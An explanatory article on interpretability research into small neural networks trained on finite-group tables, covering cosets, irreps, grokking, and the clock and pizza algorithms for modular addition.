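# Finite-group tasks as tests of what neural networks represent: modular addition, permutation groups and cosets

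## Finite groups, cosets and representations: the background

A finite group is a finite set with a rule that combines any two of its elements into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around to 0 on reaching 113. This is an example of a cyclic group. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group, the symmetric group S_5, in which combining two rearrangements means carrying out one after the other. Since 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks to combine elements of such groups, then studied the weights to find out how the networks compute the answer. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained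 network as a computation with identifiable steps. Groups suit it because mathematicians already know the structures that a network might have found.

The smallest group in which the order of multiplication matters is S_3, the six permutations of the numbers 1, 2 and 3. It contains the identity e, three swaps, (1 2), (1 3) and (2 3), and two cycles, (1 2 3) and (1 3 2). The cycle (1 2 3) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and (1 3 2) does the reverse. In a product xy, the right-hand permutation y acts first. So (1 2)(1 3) sends 1 to 3, 3 to 2 (by way of 1) and 2 to 1, which is the cycle (1 3 2). The opposite order, (1 3)(1 2), gives (1 2 3). The full table has x down the side, y along the top and xy in each cell.

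| x \ y | e | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) | (1 2) | (1 3) | (2 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | e | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) | (1 2) | (1 3) | (2 3) |
| (1 2 3) | (1 2 3) | (1 3 2) | e | (1 3) | (2 3) | (1 2) |
| (1 3 2) | (1 3 2) | e | (1 2 3) | (2 3) | (1 2) | (1 3) |
| (1 2) | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 3) | e | (1 3 2) | (1 2 3) |
| (1 3) | (1 3) | (1 2) | (2 3) | (1 2 3) | e | (1 3 2) |
| (2 3) | (2 3) | (1 3) | (1 2) | (1 3 2) | (1 2 3) | e |

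Such a table defines a learning task. For a group G with |G| elements, the table has |G| × |G| cells, and each cell is one example with two inputs, x and y, and one correct output. The researcher trains the network on a random selection of cells and tests it on the rest. The table for S_3 has only 36 cells, but the one for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 and the one for S_5 has 14,400. The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, in practice a vector of |G| entries with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It gets no digits, no ordering and no description of which object a permutation sends where, so anything it learns about the elements must come from the table.

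### Origin of the task, and grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of tables like this one, a task they compared to solving a Sudoku. They tried about a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and multiplication in S_5. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy on the other half barely moved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level. They gave the name grokking to this pattern, in which a network fits its training examples, stays at chance on everything else for a long time, and then generalises.

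The delay depends on the set-up. Power and colleagues found it typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise; with more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For S_5, with 25–30% of the table as training data, removing one percentage point of the table lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. Weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other interventions. They left it out of the division run to show how late generalisation can begin. The network never generalised on some operations; on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised, even with 95% of the table. The operation does not have to form a group, since the networks learned a rule that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even.

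Later work has reproduced the effect many times. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They report no grokking without some form of regularisation. This is in slight tension with the division run of 2022, but that run used a deeper network and noisier updates and was given far longer to train, and any of these may account for the difference. Outside algebra, *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on images of digits, film reviews and molecules, though in a slightly non-standard set-up and with a less dramatic delay. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) cites several proposed explanations for grokking, including circuit efficiency, a transition between two regimes of training, and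 noise-driven escape from metastable phases.

Grokking drew people to these tasks, but one plot in the 2022 paper bears more directly on what the networks represent. Power and colleagues took the output weights of a network trained on S_5, one vector for each permutation, and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other. The permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset of a certain ten-element subgroup or of one of its conjugates. For modular addition, the same kind of plot showed a number line running in steps of 8. Each plot shows only one network, and t-SNE can make clusters look cleaner than they are. Still, the clusters matched the structure of the group even though the network had received the 120 permutations as meaningless symbols.

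### The two networks

Most of the later work uses one of two architectures. The simpler is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) introduced it for this purpose. The MLP has separate embeddings (tables of learned vectors) for the left and right inputs, because the order of the inputs matters in a group like S_5. For S_5, each embedding vector has 256 entries. The network joins the two vectors end to end, passes them through a linear layer to 128 hidden neurons, applies the ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and maps the result linearly to 120 logits, one score for each candidate output z. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's answer.

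Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the hidden layer, so the two steps collapse into one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, accordingly write the whole network as a single formula. With slightly simplified symbols it reads:

logit(z | x, y) = b(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU( lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) )

Each hidden neuron i is described by three lists of |G| numbers: lᵢ gives its response to the left input, rᵢ its response to the right input, and uᵢ its effect on each candidate output. Its pre-activation is lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y), so the two inputs interact only through the ReLU. Without the ReLU, the logit of z would be a term in x plus a term in y plus a constant for z. Every row and every column of a group table contains each element exactly once, so the correct answer's logit, averaged over the table, would equal the average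 over all candidates, and the network could not get the whole table right.

The other architecture is the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. It reads a sequence of three tokens, x, y and an equals sign, with one embedding table of 128-entry vectors for both inputs and a learned vector for each position. Four attention heads move weighted mixtures of information between positions, bringing what is needed to the equals sign. An MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it there, and the network outputs the logits at that position. Chughtai and colleagues describe their MLP as this transformer without attention. Attention turned out to contribute little on modular addition, and their proposed algorithm does not need it. They ran both architectures in their comparisons. The training recipe is nearly the same in every paper, with the whole training set used at each step, a learning rate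 of 0.001, strong weight decay, and tens or hundreds of thousands of epochs.

The functions lᵢ, rᵢ and uᵢ each assign one number to every element of the group, so a claim about what a neuron represents is a claim about the structure of such functions. There are two standard ways to describe this structure in algebra. One can sort the elements into cosets and check whether the function is constant on each coset, or split the function into parts that belong to irreducible representations.

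### Subgroups and cosets

A subgroup is a subset of the group that is a group in its own right under the same rule. S_3 has six: the identity alone, the whole group, the three pairs that consist of e and one swap, and the set {e, (1 2 3), (1 3 2)}. Take H = {e, (1 2)}. It contains exactly the permutations that leave 3 where it is, which makes it the stabiliser of 3. Multiplying every element of H by a fixed g on the left gives the left coset gH, and multiplying on the right gives the right coset Hg. All cosets of H have the same size, and the left ones between them cover the group without overlap, as do the right ones. (It follows that the size of a subgroup divides the size of the group.)

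| Cosets of H = {e, (1 2)} | Members | What the members share |
|---|---|---|
| H, both left and right | e, (1 2) | 3 stays at 3 |
| Left coset (1 3)H | (1 3), (1 2 3) | 3 goes to 1 |
| Left coset (2 3)H | (2 3), (1 3 2) | 3 goes to 2 |
| Right coset H(1 3) | (1 3), (1 3 2) | 1 goes to 3 |
| Right coset H(2 3) | (2 3), (1 2 3) | 2 goes to 3 |

Each left coset of a point's stabiliser contains all the permutations that send that point to a given position, and each right coset contains all the permutations that send a given point to the stabilised point's position. In S_3, the left and right cosets partition the six elements differently.

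The subgroup A_3 = {e, (1 2 3), (1 3 2)}, by contrast, has the same left and right cosets. It contains the even permutations, those that take an even number of swaps to build, and its only other coset contains the three swaps, which are odd. The product of an even permutation and an odd one is always odd, and the product of two odd ones is always even. The table of S_3 above has this pattern in its four 3 × 3 blocks. A subgroup whose left and right cosets coincide is called normal, and its cosets multiply as if each were a single element. They form a smaller group, the quotient, which here has two elements and works like the addition of even and odd numbers.

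That fails for H. The left coset (1 3)H contains (1 3) and (1 2 3). The square of (1 3) is e, which leaves 3 in place, but the square of (1 2 3) is (1 3 2), which sends 3 to 2, so the two squares lie in different left cosets. This happens because xy sends 3 to wherever x sends y(3). If y sends 3 to 1, the result depends on where x sends 1, but the left coset of x determines only where x sends 3. A network that stored only the left cosets of H for both inputs therefore could not compute the left coset of the product.

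The right coset of x and the left coset of y together determine whether the product xy fixes 3. If y sends 3 to 1 and x sends 1 to 3, then xy fixes 3. In coset terms, any x in the right coset H(1 3) times any y in the left coset (1 3)H lies in H. If instead y sends 3 to 1 and x sends 2 to 3, then xy moves 3, but the two cosets don't determine where.

The stabilisers of 1, 2 and 3 are the same subgroup up to a renaming of the points. If H is the stabiliser of 3 and g sends 3 to 1, then gHg⁻¹ (undo g, apply an element of H, redo g) is the stabiliser of 1. Subgroups related in this way are conjugate, and a subgroup is normal if its only conjugate is itself. Every left coset of a subgroup is also a right coset of one of its conjugates. For example, the permutations that send 1 to 3 form a left coset of the stabiliser of 1 and a right coset of the stabiliser of 3.

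In a commutative group such as addition modulo n, every subgroup is normal. Modulo 6, the cosets of {0, 3} are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and the cosets of two numbers determine the coset of their sum. Addition modulo 113 has no subgroups except the identity and the whole group, because 113 is prime. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) count 156 subgroups of S_5 in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. Apart from the identity and the whole group, only A_5, the group of 60 even permutations, is normal. The quotient by A_5 gives only a permutation's parity, so a network trained on S_5 cannot rely on a quotient for anything else.

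### Irreps, characters and the Fourier transform

A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g of a group so that multiplying matrices reproduces multiplication in the group, meaning ρ(xy) = ρ(x)ρ(y). The natural representation of S_3 uses 3 × 3 permutation matrices, which shuffle the entries of a list of three numbers. Shuffling leaves a list with three equal entries unchanged, and a list whose entries sum to zero still sums to zero afterward. The space of lists therefore splits into a line, where the matrices change nothing, and a plane, where all the change happens. A representation that cannot be split further in this way is called irreducible, or an irrep for short.

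S_3 has three irreps. The trivial irrep sends every element to 1. The sign irrep sends even permutations to 1 and odd ones to −1. The standard irrep acts on the plane just described. If we picture an equilateral triangle in that plane with its corners labelled 1, 2 and 3, the cycles rotate it by a third of a turn and the swaps reflect it. With corner 3 on the horizontal axis, the matrices are as follows, each written as two rows.

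| Element | Trivial | Sign | Standard irrep | Trace of the standard matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| (1 2 3) | 1 | 1 | (−1/2, −√3/2), (√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| (1 3 2) | 1 | 1 | (−1/2, √3/2), (−√3/2, −1/2) | −1 |
| (1 2) | 1 | −1 | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 0 |
| (1 3) | 1 | −1 | (−1/2, √3/2), (√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| (2 3) | 1 | −1 | (−1/2, −√3/2), (−√3/2, 1/2) | 0 |

The last column gives the character of the standard irrep, which maps each group element to the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries). Characters take the same value on elements that differ only by a relabelling, so all three swaps have the value 0. The maximum of a character also matters for the networks. Chughtai and colleagues include a short proof that the trace of a d-dimensional real representation never exceeds d and reaches d only where the matrix is the identity. The character of xyz⁻¹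 is therefore as large as possible when z = xy. The standard irrep of S_3 is faithful, meaning that different elements have different matrices, so only the correct z reaches this maximum. The sign irrep is not faithful, and every z with the same parity as xy reaches its maximum.

The squares of the dimensions of a group's complex irreps add up to the order of the group. For S_3 the sum is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. S_5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, whose squares add up to 120. Real matrices give the same list of irreps for symmetric groups but not for cyclic groups. The natural real irreps of addition modulo n are rotations of a circle, in which the number a becomes a turn by 2πfa/n, where the whole number f is called the frequency. Over the complex numbers, each such rotation (except a half-turn) splits into two one-dimensional irreps. Modulo 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies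 besides the trivial irrep, so the squares add up to 1 + 2 × 56 = 113.

These sums of squares count something. A function on G is a list of |G| numbers, and each irrep of dimension d accounts for d² of those |G| dimensions. The group Fourier transform carries out the split. For a function f and an irrep ρ it computes the matrix

f̂(ρ) = Σ f(g) ρ(g), summed over all g in G,

and the original function comes back as

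f(g) = (1/|G|) Σ d · tr( f̂(ρ) ρ(g⁻¹) ), summed over all irreps ρ, with d the dimension of each.

For a cyclic group, the group Fourier transform is the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves. For S_3, it decomposes any function into a constant, a multiple of the sign, and a linear combination of the four matrix entries of the standard representation.

Let f be 1 on H = {e, (1 2)} and 0 elsewhere. The trivial irrep gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the sign irrep gives 1 − 1 = 0. The standard irrep gives the sum of the matrices of e and (1 2), whose only non-zero entry is a 2 in the top left corner. Combining these gives f(g) = (2 + 4m)/6, where m is the top left entry of the matrix of g⁻¹. That entry is 1 for e and (1 2) and −1/2 for the other four elements, so the formula gives 1 on H and 0 elsewhere. Apart from its average, then, membership of H lies entirely in the standard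 irrep, while membership of A_3 lies entirely in the sign irrep. Stander and colleagues prove more generally that a function that is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup has a component in an irrep only if the matrices of that subgroup all fix a common non-zero vector.

This overlap causes much of the difficulty in interpreting these networks. A neuron whose response depends only on where the permutation sends 3 is constant on cosets, and its Fourier transform contains only one irrep besides a constant. Checking either description alone would therefore seem to confirm it. Some functions, though, fit only one of the two descriptions. The character of the standard irrep of S_3 belongs to a single irrep, but it takes the value 2 only at e, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than {e}. In S_5, the membership function of the subgroup made of e and one swap is constant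 on that subgroup's cosets, but it spreads over five non-trivial irreps, none contributing more than about 31%, according to Stander and colleagues.

### Why researchers use groups

Researchers use finite-group tasks partly because they can test a network on every possible input. A network trained on S_5 has 14,400 inputs, so a researcher can run them all, with and without some part of the network, and measure the exact accuracy. Wu and colleagues point out that realistic settings have too many inputs for this brute-force check. The networks also train quickly enough to repeat the training many times. Stander and colleagues put the training time on a single graphics card at about 8 hours for an S_5 model and about 100 hours for an S_6 model, and they trained 128 S_5 models and 100 S_6 models from different random starts.

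Finite groups are also useful test cases because their subgroups and irreps can be listed in full. S_5 has 156 subgroups and seven irreps, so a program can compare every neuron with every candidate and report the best match, whereas work on language models usually has to begin by guessing what a neuron might respond to. A network trained on a group task may use a method that isn't on the list, but researchers can then see that the candidates don't match.

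Changing the group changes the algebra but leaves the rest of the experiment the same. Chughtai and colleagues used seven groups to test whether networks trained on similar tasks arrive at similar solutions. Two of these were addition modulo 118 and the 118 symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon. Both give a table of 118 × 118 arbitrary symbols, but only the first group is commutative. Renaming the elements does not change the task. Power and colleagues note that, for the network, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as addition modulo p − 1. Modulo 7, for example, every non-zero number is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵, so 2 × 6 = 5 corresponds to adding the exponents, 2 + 3 = 5. Any difference between the two tasks in training must come from the random initialization or the random choice of examples.

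Researchers disagreed at first about what the trained networks do, even though so much of the mathematics was known beforehand. Two teams studied the same MLP on the same group, and one explained it by irreps and the other by cosets. Part of the difficulty is that an explanation has to answer two separate questions, which structure is present in the weights and which structure the network uses to produce its answer. In the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues, the embedding has sizeable components at six frequencies, but the later layers make significant use of only five. A Fourier transform or a search through the subgroups can find all six. To find out that the later layers make little use of one of them, someone has to trace what those layers read, or remove that frequency and see whether the answers change.

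## Addition modulo a prime: numbers placed on circles

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 adds numbers roughly the way a clock does. On a clock face, adding three hours turns the hand through a quarter of the circle, and a hand that passes 12 starts again at 1 without any extra rule. The network uses several circles at once, each with 113 positions and its own frequency f, and places the number a at the angle 2πfa/113. With f = 14, for example, going from a to a + 1 moves 14 positions around the circle. Because 113 is prime, the numbers fill all 113 positions at every frequency, and only their order changes.

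Nanda and colleagues call the procedure Fourier multiplication. If w stands for 2πf/113, it runs as follows for each frequency.

1. The embedding turns x into the pair cos wx, sin wx, and y into the pair cos wy, sin wy.
2. The attention heads and the MLP multiply these numbers and combine the products into cos w(x+y) = cos wx cos wy − sin wx sin wy and sin w(x+y) = sin wx cos wy + cos wx sin wy.
3. The output weights for a candidate z contain cos wz and sin wz. Its logit therefore receives cos w(x+y) cos wz + sin w(x+y) sin wz, which equals cos w(x+y−z).
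4. The logit of z is the sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

If x = 100 and y = 50, the correct answer is 37. When z = 37, x + y − z is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1. For every other z, the angle is not a whole number of turns, so the cosine is less than 1. Steps 1, 3 and 4 involve only lookup tables and sums, which a network can do with linear layers. Step 2 multiplies a function of x by a function of y, which requires the network's nonlinear parts.

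### Why one circle is not enough

With f = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/113), about 0.9985. The correct answer still has the highest logit, but only by 0.0015, so its neighbours get almost the same probability. To widen that gap to 10, the network would have to multiply the cosine by about 6,500, and weight decay penalises weights of that size. Any other frequency has the same problem, because some wrong answer is always one place away on the circle. With f = 14, it is the answer off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one place short of a full circle.

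But the near misses differ between frequencies. At f = 35, an answer off by 8 lies almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. Adding the waves therefore keeps the peak at the correct answer and flattens the other peaks. The table gives the scores for the five frequencies that the network of Nanda and colleagues uses, with each frequency weighted equally.

| Distance of z from the correct answer | f = 14 | f = 35 | f = 41 | f = 42 | f = 52 | Sum |
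|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are those off by 16. The correct answer now leads them by 2.41 instead of 0.0015, so multiplying each wave by about 4 is enough to give it a lead of 10 units.

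### The evidence from weights and ablations

The first evidence for this algorithm comes from the network's output end. After the ReLU, only linear maps connect the 512 neurons to the 113 logits, if we ignore a small direct path around the MLP. Nanda and colleagues multiplied these maps into one matrix and found that ten directions nearly reproduce it, a cosine and a sine for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The remainder has less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They then measured the neurons' activations along each direction. The algorithm predicts a multiple of cos w(x+y) or sin w(x+y), and such a multiple explains 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance. For example, the identity for cos w(x+y) requires a cos wx cos wy term and a sin wx sin wy term with coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the two largest terms for the cosine at f = 42 are 64.6 cos wx cos wy and −68.5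 sin wx sin wy.

A weighted sum of the five cosines cos w(x+y−z) explains 95% of the variance in the logits, about 1.4 million over all inputs and candidates. The small number of frequencies is more informative than the cosine form, because any network that scored candidates purely by their distance from the correct sum would have logits of this form, with up to 56 frequencies.

The ablations test whether the network depends on this structure by measuring the loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Guessing uniformly among 113 candidates gives a loss of 4.73.

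| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fitted formulas in one frequency replace 433 of the 512 neurons | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neurons keep only their cos w(x+y) and sin w(x+y) parts at the five frequencies | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Neuron activations keep only the ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Neuron activations lose the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Logits keep only the five frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

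Removing the ten directions makes the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else makes it slightly better. The improvement is tiny because the unaltered network already answers every input correctly. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raises the loss considerably, but deleting any other frequency does no harm.

The result holds beyond this one network. Four more runs from other random starts each ended with three or four frequencies, and the set differed each time. Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of training data, the depth and the modulus (53 and 109), and report that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm. The sum of cosines explains between 84% and 99% of the logit variance in nearly all of these networks, but only 64% in one run that used two frequencies. Networks regularised with light dropout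 (switching off random neurons during training) instead of weight decay used eight or nine frequencies, and the sum explains 71–74% of their logit variance.

### The circles form before the network generalises

Once they knew the key frequencies that the trained network used, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how far the circles had developed at earlier stages of training. Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only the key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after those frequencies are removed from the logits, and it rises as the network's answers come to depend on them.

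In the first 1,400 epochs, training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without the circles. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The network was moving from memorised answers to the circles. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. At least in this network, then, grokking was delayed partly because the memorised solution still had to be removed after the new one had formed.

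*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes grokking as the controlled setting in which such progress measures have been most completely demonstrated. But in practice, researchers need the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the change will come.

### Adding angles or averaging points

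Step 2 is only partly explained so far. Attention can do some of the multiplying. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, a head's weight on x is close to ½ plus a multiple of g(x) − g(y), where g is a wave of one frequency, and the rest of the weight goes to y. The head multiplies these weights by what it reads from x and y, so its output contains products such as cos wx cos wy. But only two of the four heads work this way, at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite patterns that cancel, and together they enlarge the embeddings. The products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the ReLU neurons.

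Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied what happens when attention cannot multiply. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight whatever the input. A network with constant attention amounts to an MLP applied to the sum of the two embeddings. In the first two networks they compared, the embeddings formed circles, but the rest of the computation seemed to differ. They named the procedure with ordinary attention the clock, because it adds angles as described above, and the one with constant attention the pizza.

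The pizza procedure averages the two points on the circle. With w now standing for 2πf/59, the midpoint is

cos(w(x−y)/2) · ( cos(w(x+y)/2), sin(w(x+y)/2) ).

Its direction is half the angle that the network needs, and its distance from the centre depends on how far apart x and y lie. The sum x + y matters only modulo 59, which fixes the half-angle only up to a half-turn. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the region around the line consists of two opposite slices of the pizza. Doubling the angle merges the two slices, because a half-turn becomes a full turn. The network then compares the result with the point for z, as the clock does. The two formulas for the logit at one frequency are:

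- clock: cos w(x+y−z)
- pizza: |cos(w(x−y)/2)| · cos w(x+y−z)

A network can use absolute values to double an angle approximately, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value as |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 average to the exact centre, and so do 2 and 8, so the average doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a weak signal because the factor |cos(w(x−y)/2)| is small.

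Zhong and colleagues devised two measures to distinguish the procedures. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of x and y. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random choices of x, y and z. The gradients agree under the pizza formula but generally differ under the clock formula, where the effect of changing x's embedding depends on y and vice versa. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits among pairs with the same difference x − y, averaged over all differences and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference alone determines the correct logit.

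| | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only the three main circles kept in the embedding | 100% | 91.4% |

The gradient result for the constant-attention network is weak evidence because, apart from one direct connection, that architecture adds the two embeddings before doing anything else with them. Reducing its embedding to a single circle gives better evidence. The pizza formula then explains about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula, and accuracy falls to zero at particular values of x − y, as the pizza formula predicts.

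Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention in varying proportions and found that the algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of ordinary attention grew. In wider networks, the change came at a higher share. After several tries, they trained a network of width 1,024 that used the pizza algorithm with fully ordinary attention. These comparisons cover only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, about 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect validation accuracy. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' algorithms for later study.

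### How ReLU neurons double an angle

The formula |cos t| − |sin t| needs only four neurons, spaced 90 degrees apart. A trained network has a hundred or more neurons for each frequency, at many different angles. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how their outputs add up to give a doubled angle in constant-attention transformers trained on addition modulo 59.

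At a given frequency, neuron i receives a multiple of cos(s + φᵢ), where s = w(x+y)/2 is the half-angle from the pizza formula and φᵢ is a phase particular to the neuron. The factor that depends on x − y is the same for all these neurons and can be set aside for the moment. The ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave. What is left is no longer a pure wave, and with θ = s + φᵢ its Fourier series is

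ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + ½ cos θ + (2/3π) cos 2θ − …

The third term has the doubled angle 2θ = w(x+y) + 2φᵢ, so every neuron contains the required wave, mixed with a constant, the original wave and some higher-frequency waves.

The output weights separate it out. Yip and colleagues found that the effect of neuron i on candidate z is close to a multiple of cos(wz + 2φᵢ), with a phase twice that of the input. Summing over many neurons whose phases spread evenly round the circle then approximates an integral over the phase φ:

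∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) · cos(wz + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(x+y−z), taken over a full circle.

The other terms of the series average out to zero because their phases do not stay aligned with 2φ. If the factor that depends on x − y is negative, θ shifts by a half-turn and 2θ by a full turn. The full turn has no effect, so only the factor's absolute value appears in the pizza formula.

In this picture, each neuron is one rectangle in a numerical integration. Its phase determines the rectangle's position, and the size of its weights determines the width. The main network of Yip and colleagues uses the frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22, and the sum over its neurons differs from the exact integral by 3–5%. They also bounded the error using the weights alone, without running the network on every input, but these bounds are much looser, at 48–70%.

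They repeated the analysis on 151 networks trained from different random starts. In 100 of these, every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output. The measured errors in these 100 were below 10% for 82% of the network-frequency pairs, but only 54 of the networks had phases that passed the test for even spacing. Numerical integration therefore describes most of these networks well, but a substantial minority less well or not at all.

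In the main network, the clock formula fits the complete logits better than the pizza formula, with R² values (the share of variance explained) of 0.98 and 0.86, even though attention is constant and cannot multiply. Yip and colleagues traced this to a weaker second frequency in each neuron, usually twice the main one. For example, a neuron with main frequency 12 also responds at 24. These second frequencies add a term proportional to −cos w(x−y) · cos w(x+y−z) to the logits, which is largest when x and y are at opposite points on the circle, where the pizza signal fails.

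The factor |cos(w(x−y)/2)| varies between 0 and 1, but if the network subtracts 0.42 times cos w(x−y) from it, the result varies only between about 0.42 and 0.72. The logits then depend much less on the difference between x and y, and look like those of a clock. Zhong and colleagues had already seen the extra circles, which they call accompanying pizzas, and judged them unimportant by the end of training, since their network kept 99.7% accuracy without them. Both findings can be true, because a component can change the logits a good deal without changing which one is highest.

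### Whether the clock and the pizza differ

If a network without multiplicative attention can produce clock-like logits, the shape of the logits does not show how the network computed them. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* and argue that networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention implement the same algorithm.

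Their argument concerns the pre-activations of the first layer of neurons. They model each one as

cos(wx + φᴸ) + cos(wy + φᴿ),

with separate phases for the left and right inputs. This is a special case of the sum lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y) in the formula for the one-hidden-layer MLP. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, the whole group of neurons at one frequency carries just two numbers, cos wx + cos wy and sin wx + sin wy. Plotted for all pairs, these fill a disc, and they are twice the pizza midpoint. If the phases vary independently, the group carries four numbers, the positions of x and y on their separate circles. The pairs then lie on a torus, the surface of a ring. In neither case do the pre-activations form the single circle that the clock account puts straight after attention.

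Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then checked which shape occurs. They took the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock and a pizza, and applied principal component analysis (finding the directions of greatest variation) to a group of neurons in each. Both networks produced the disc, with more than 99% of the variance in two dimensions. They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded the pair (x, y) at which each neuron peaks. With either kind of attention, the peaks lay mostly near the diagonal x = y, as equal phases require. An MLP that joins the two embeddings end to end instead of adding them produced the torus.

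The torus case is relevant to work on other groups because the MLP of Chughtai and colleagues joins its inputs in this way. In this case, the factor that depends on x − y becomes |cos(w(x−y)/2 + δ)|, where δ is half the difference between the neuron's two phases. Different neurons respond weakly at different values of x − y, so the weakness averages out over many neurons. Such a network can produce clock-like logits using only ReLU neurons, provided its output phases match φᴸ + φᴿ.

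The claim that the two transformers run the same algorithm is somewhat too strong for the evidence. In the same paper's statistical tests, they differ significantly on every measure. The difference is small for the positions of the peaks but large for gradient symmetricity, although some individual networks are still hard to classify by either of the older measures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention receive a term in x + y before the ReLU, and they describe attention there as a weak nonlinearity. This is consistent with the two multiplying heads in the modular-addition transformer of Nanda and colleagues. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained their new networks differently from those of 2023, with small batches and a very light weight penalty, so the proportions may not carry over.

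A more cautious reading is that both kinds of transformer place the numbers on circles and mostly add the two points, and that the ReLU does most of the multiplying, while ordinary attention contributes some products. The clock and the pizza would then be two ends of a range. This reading also reconciles two descriptions of the neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' values after the ReLU with products of two waves, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues fitted the values before the ReLU with a plain sum of waves. The ReLU turns the sum into the products.

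### The limits of a prime modulus

These results on modular addition do not help decide whether networks compute with irreps or with cosets. The circles are the irreps of the cyclic group, so the Fourier algorithm is an irrep algorithm almost by definition. Over the complex numbers these irreps are one-dimensional, so each matrix has a single entry, which is also its character. This makes it hard to distinguish a network that multiplies whole matrices and takes their trace from one that uses some of the entries in another way. These computations differ in S_5, where most of the irreps have dimension 4 or more.

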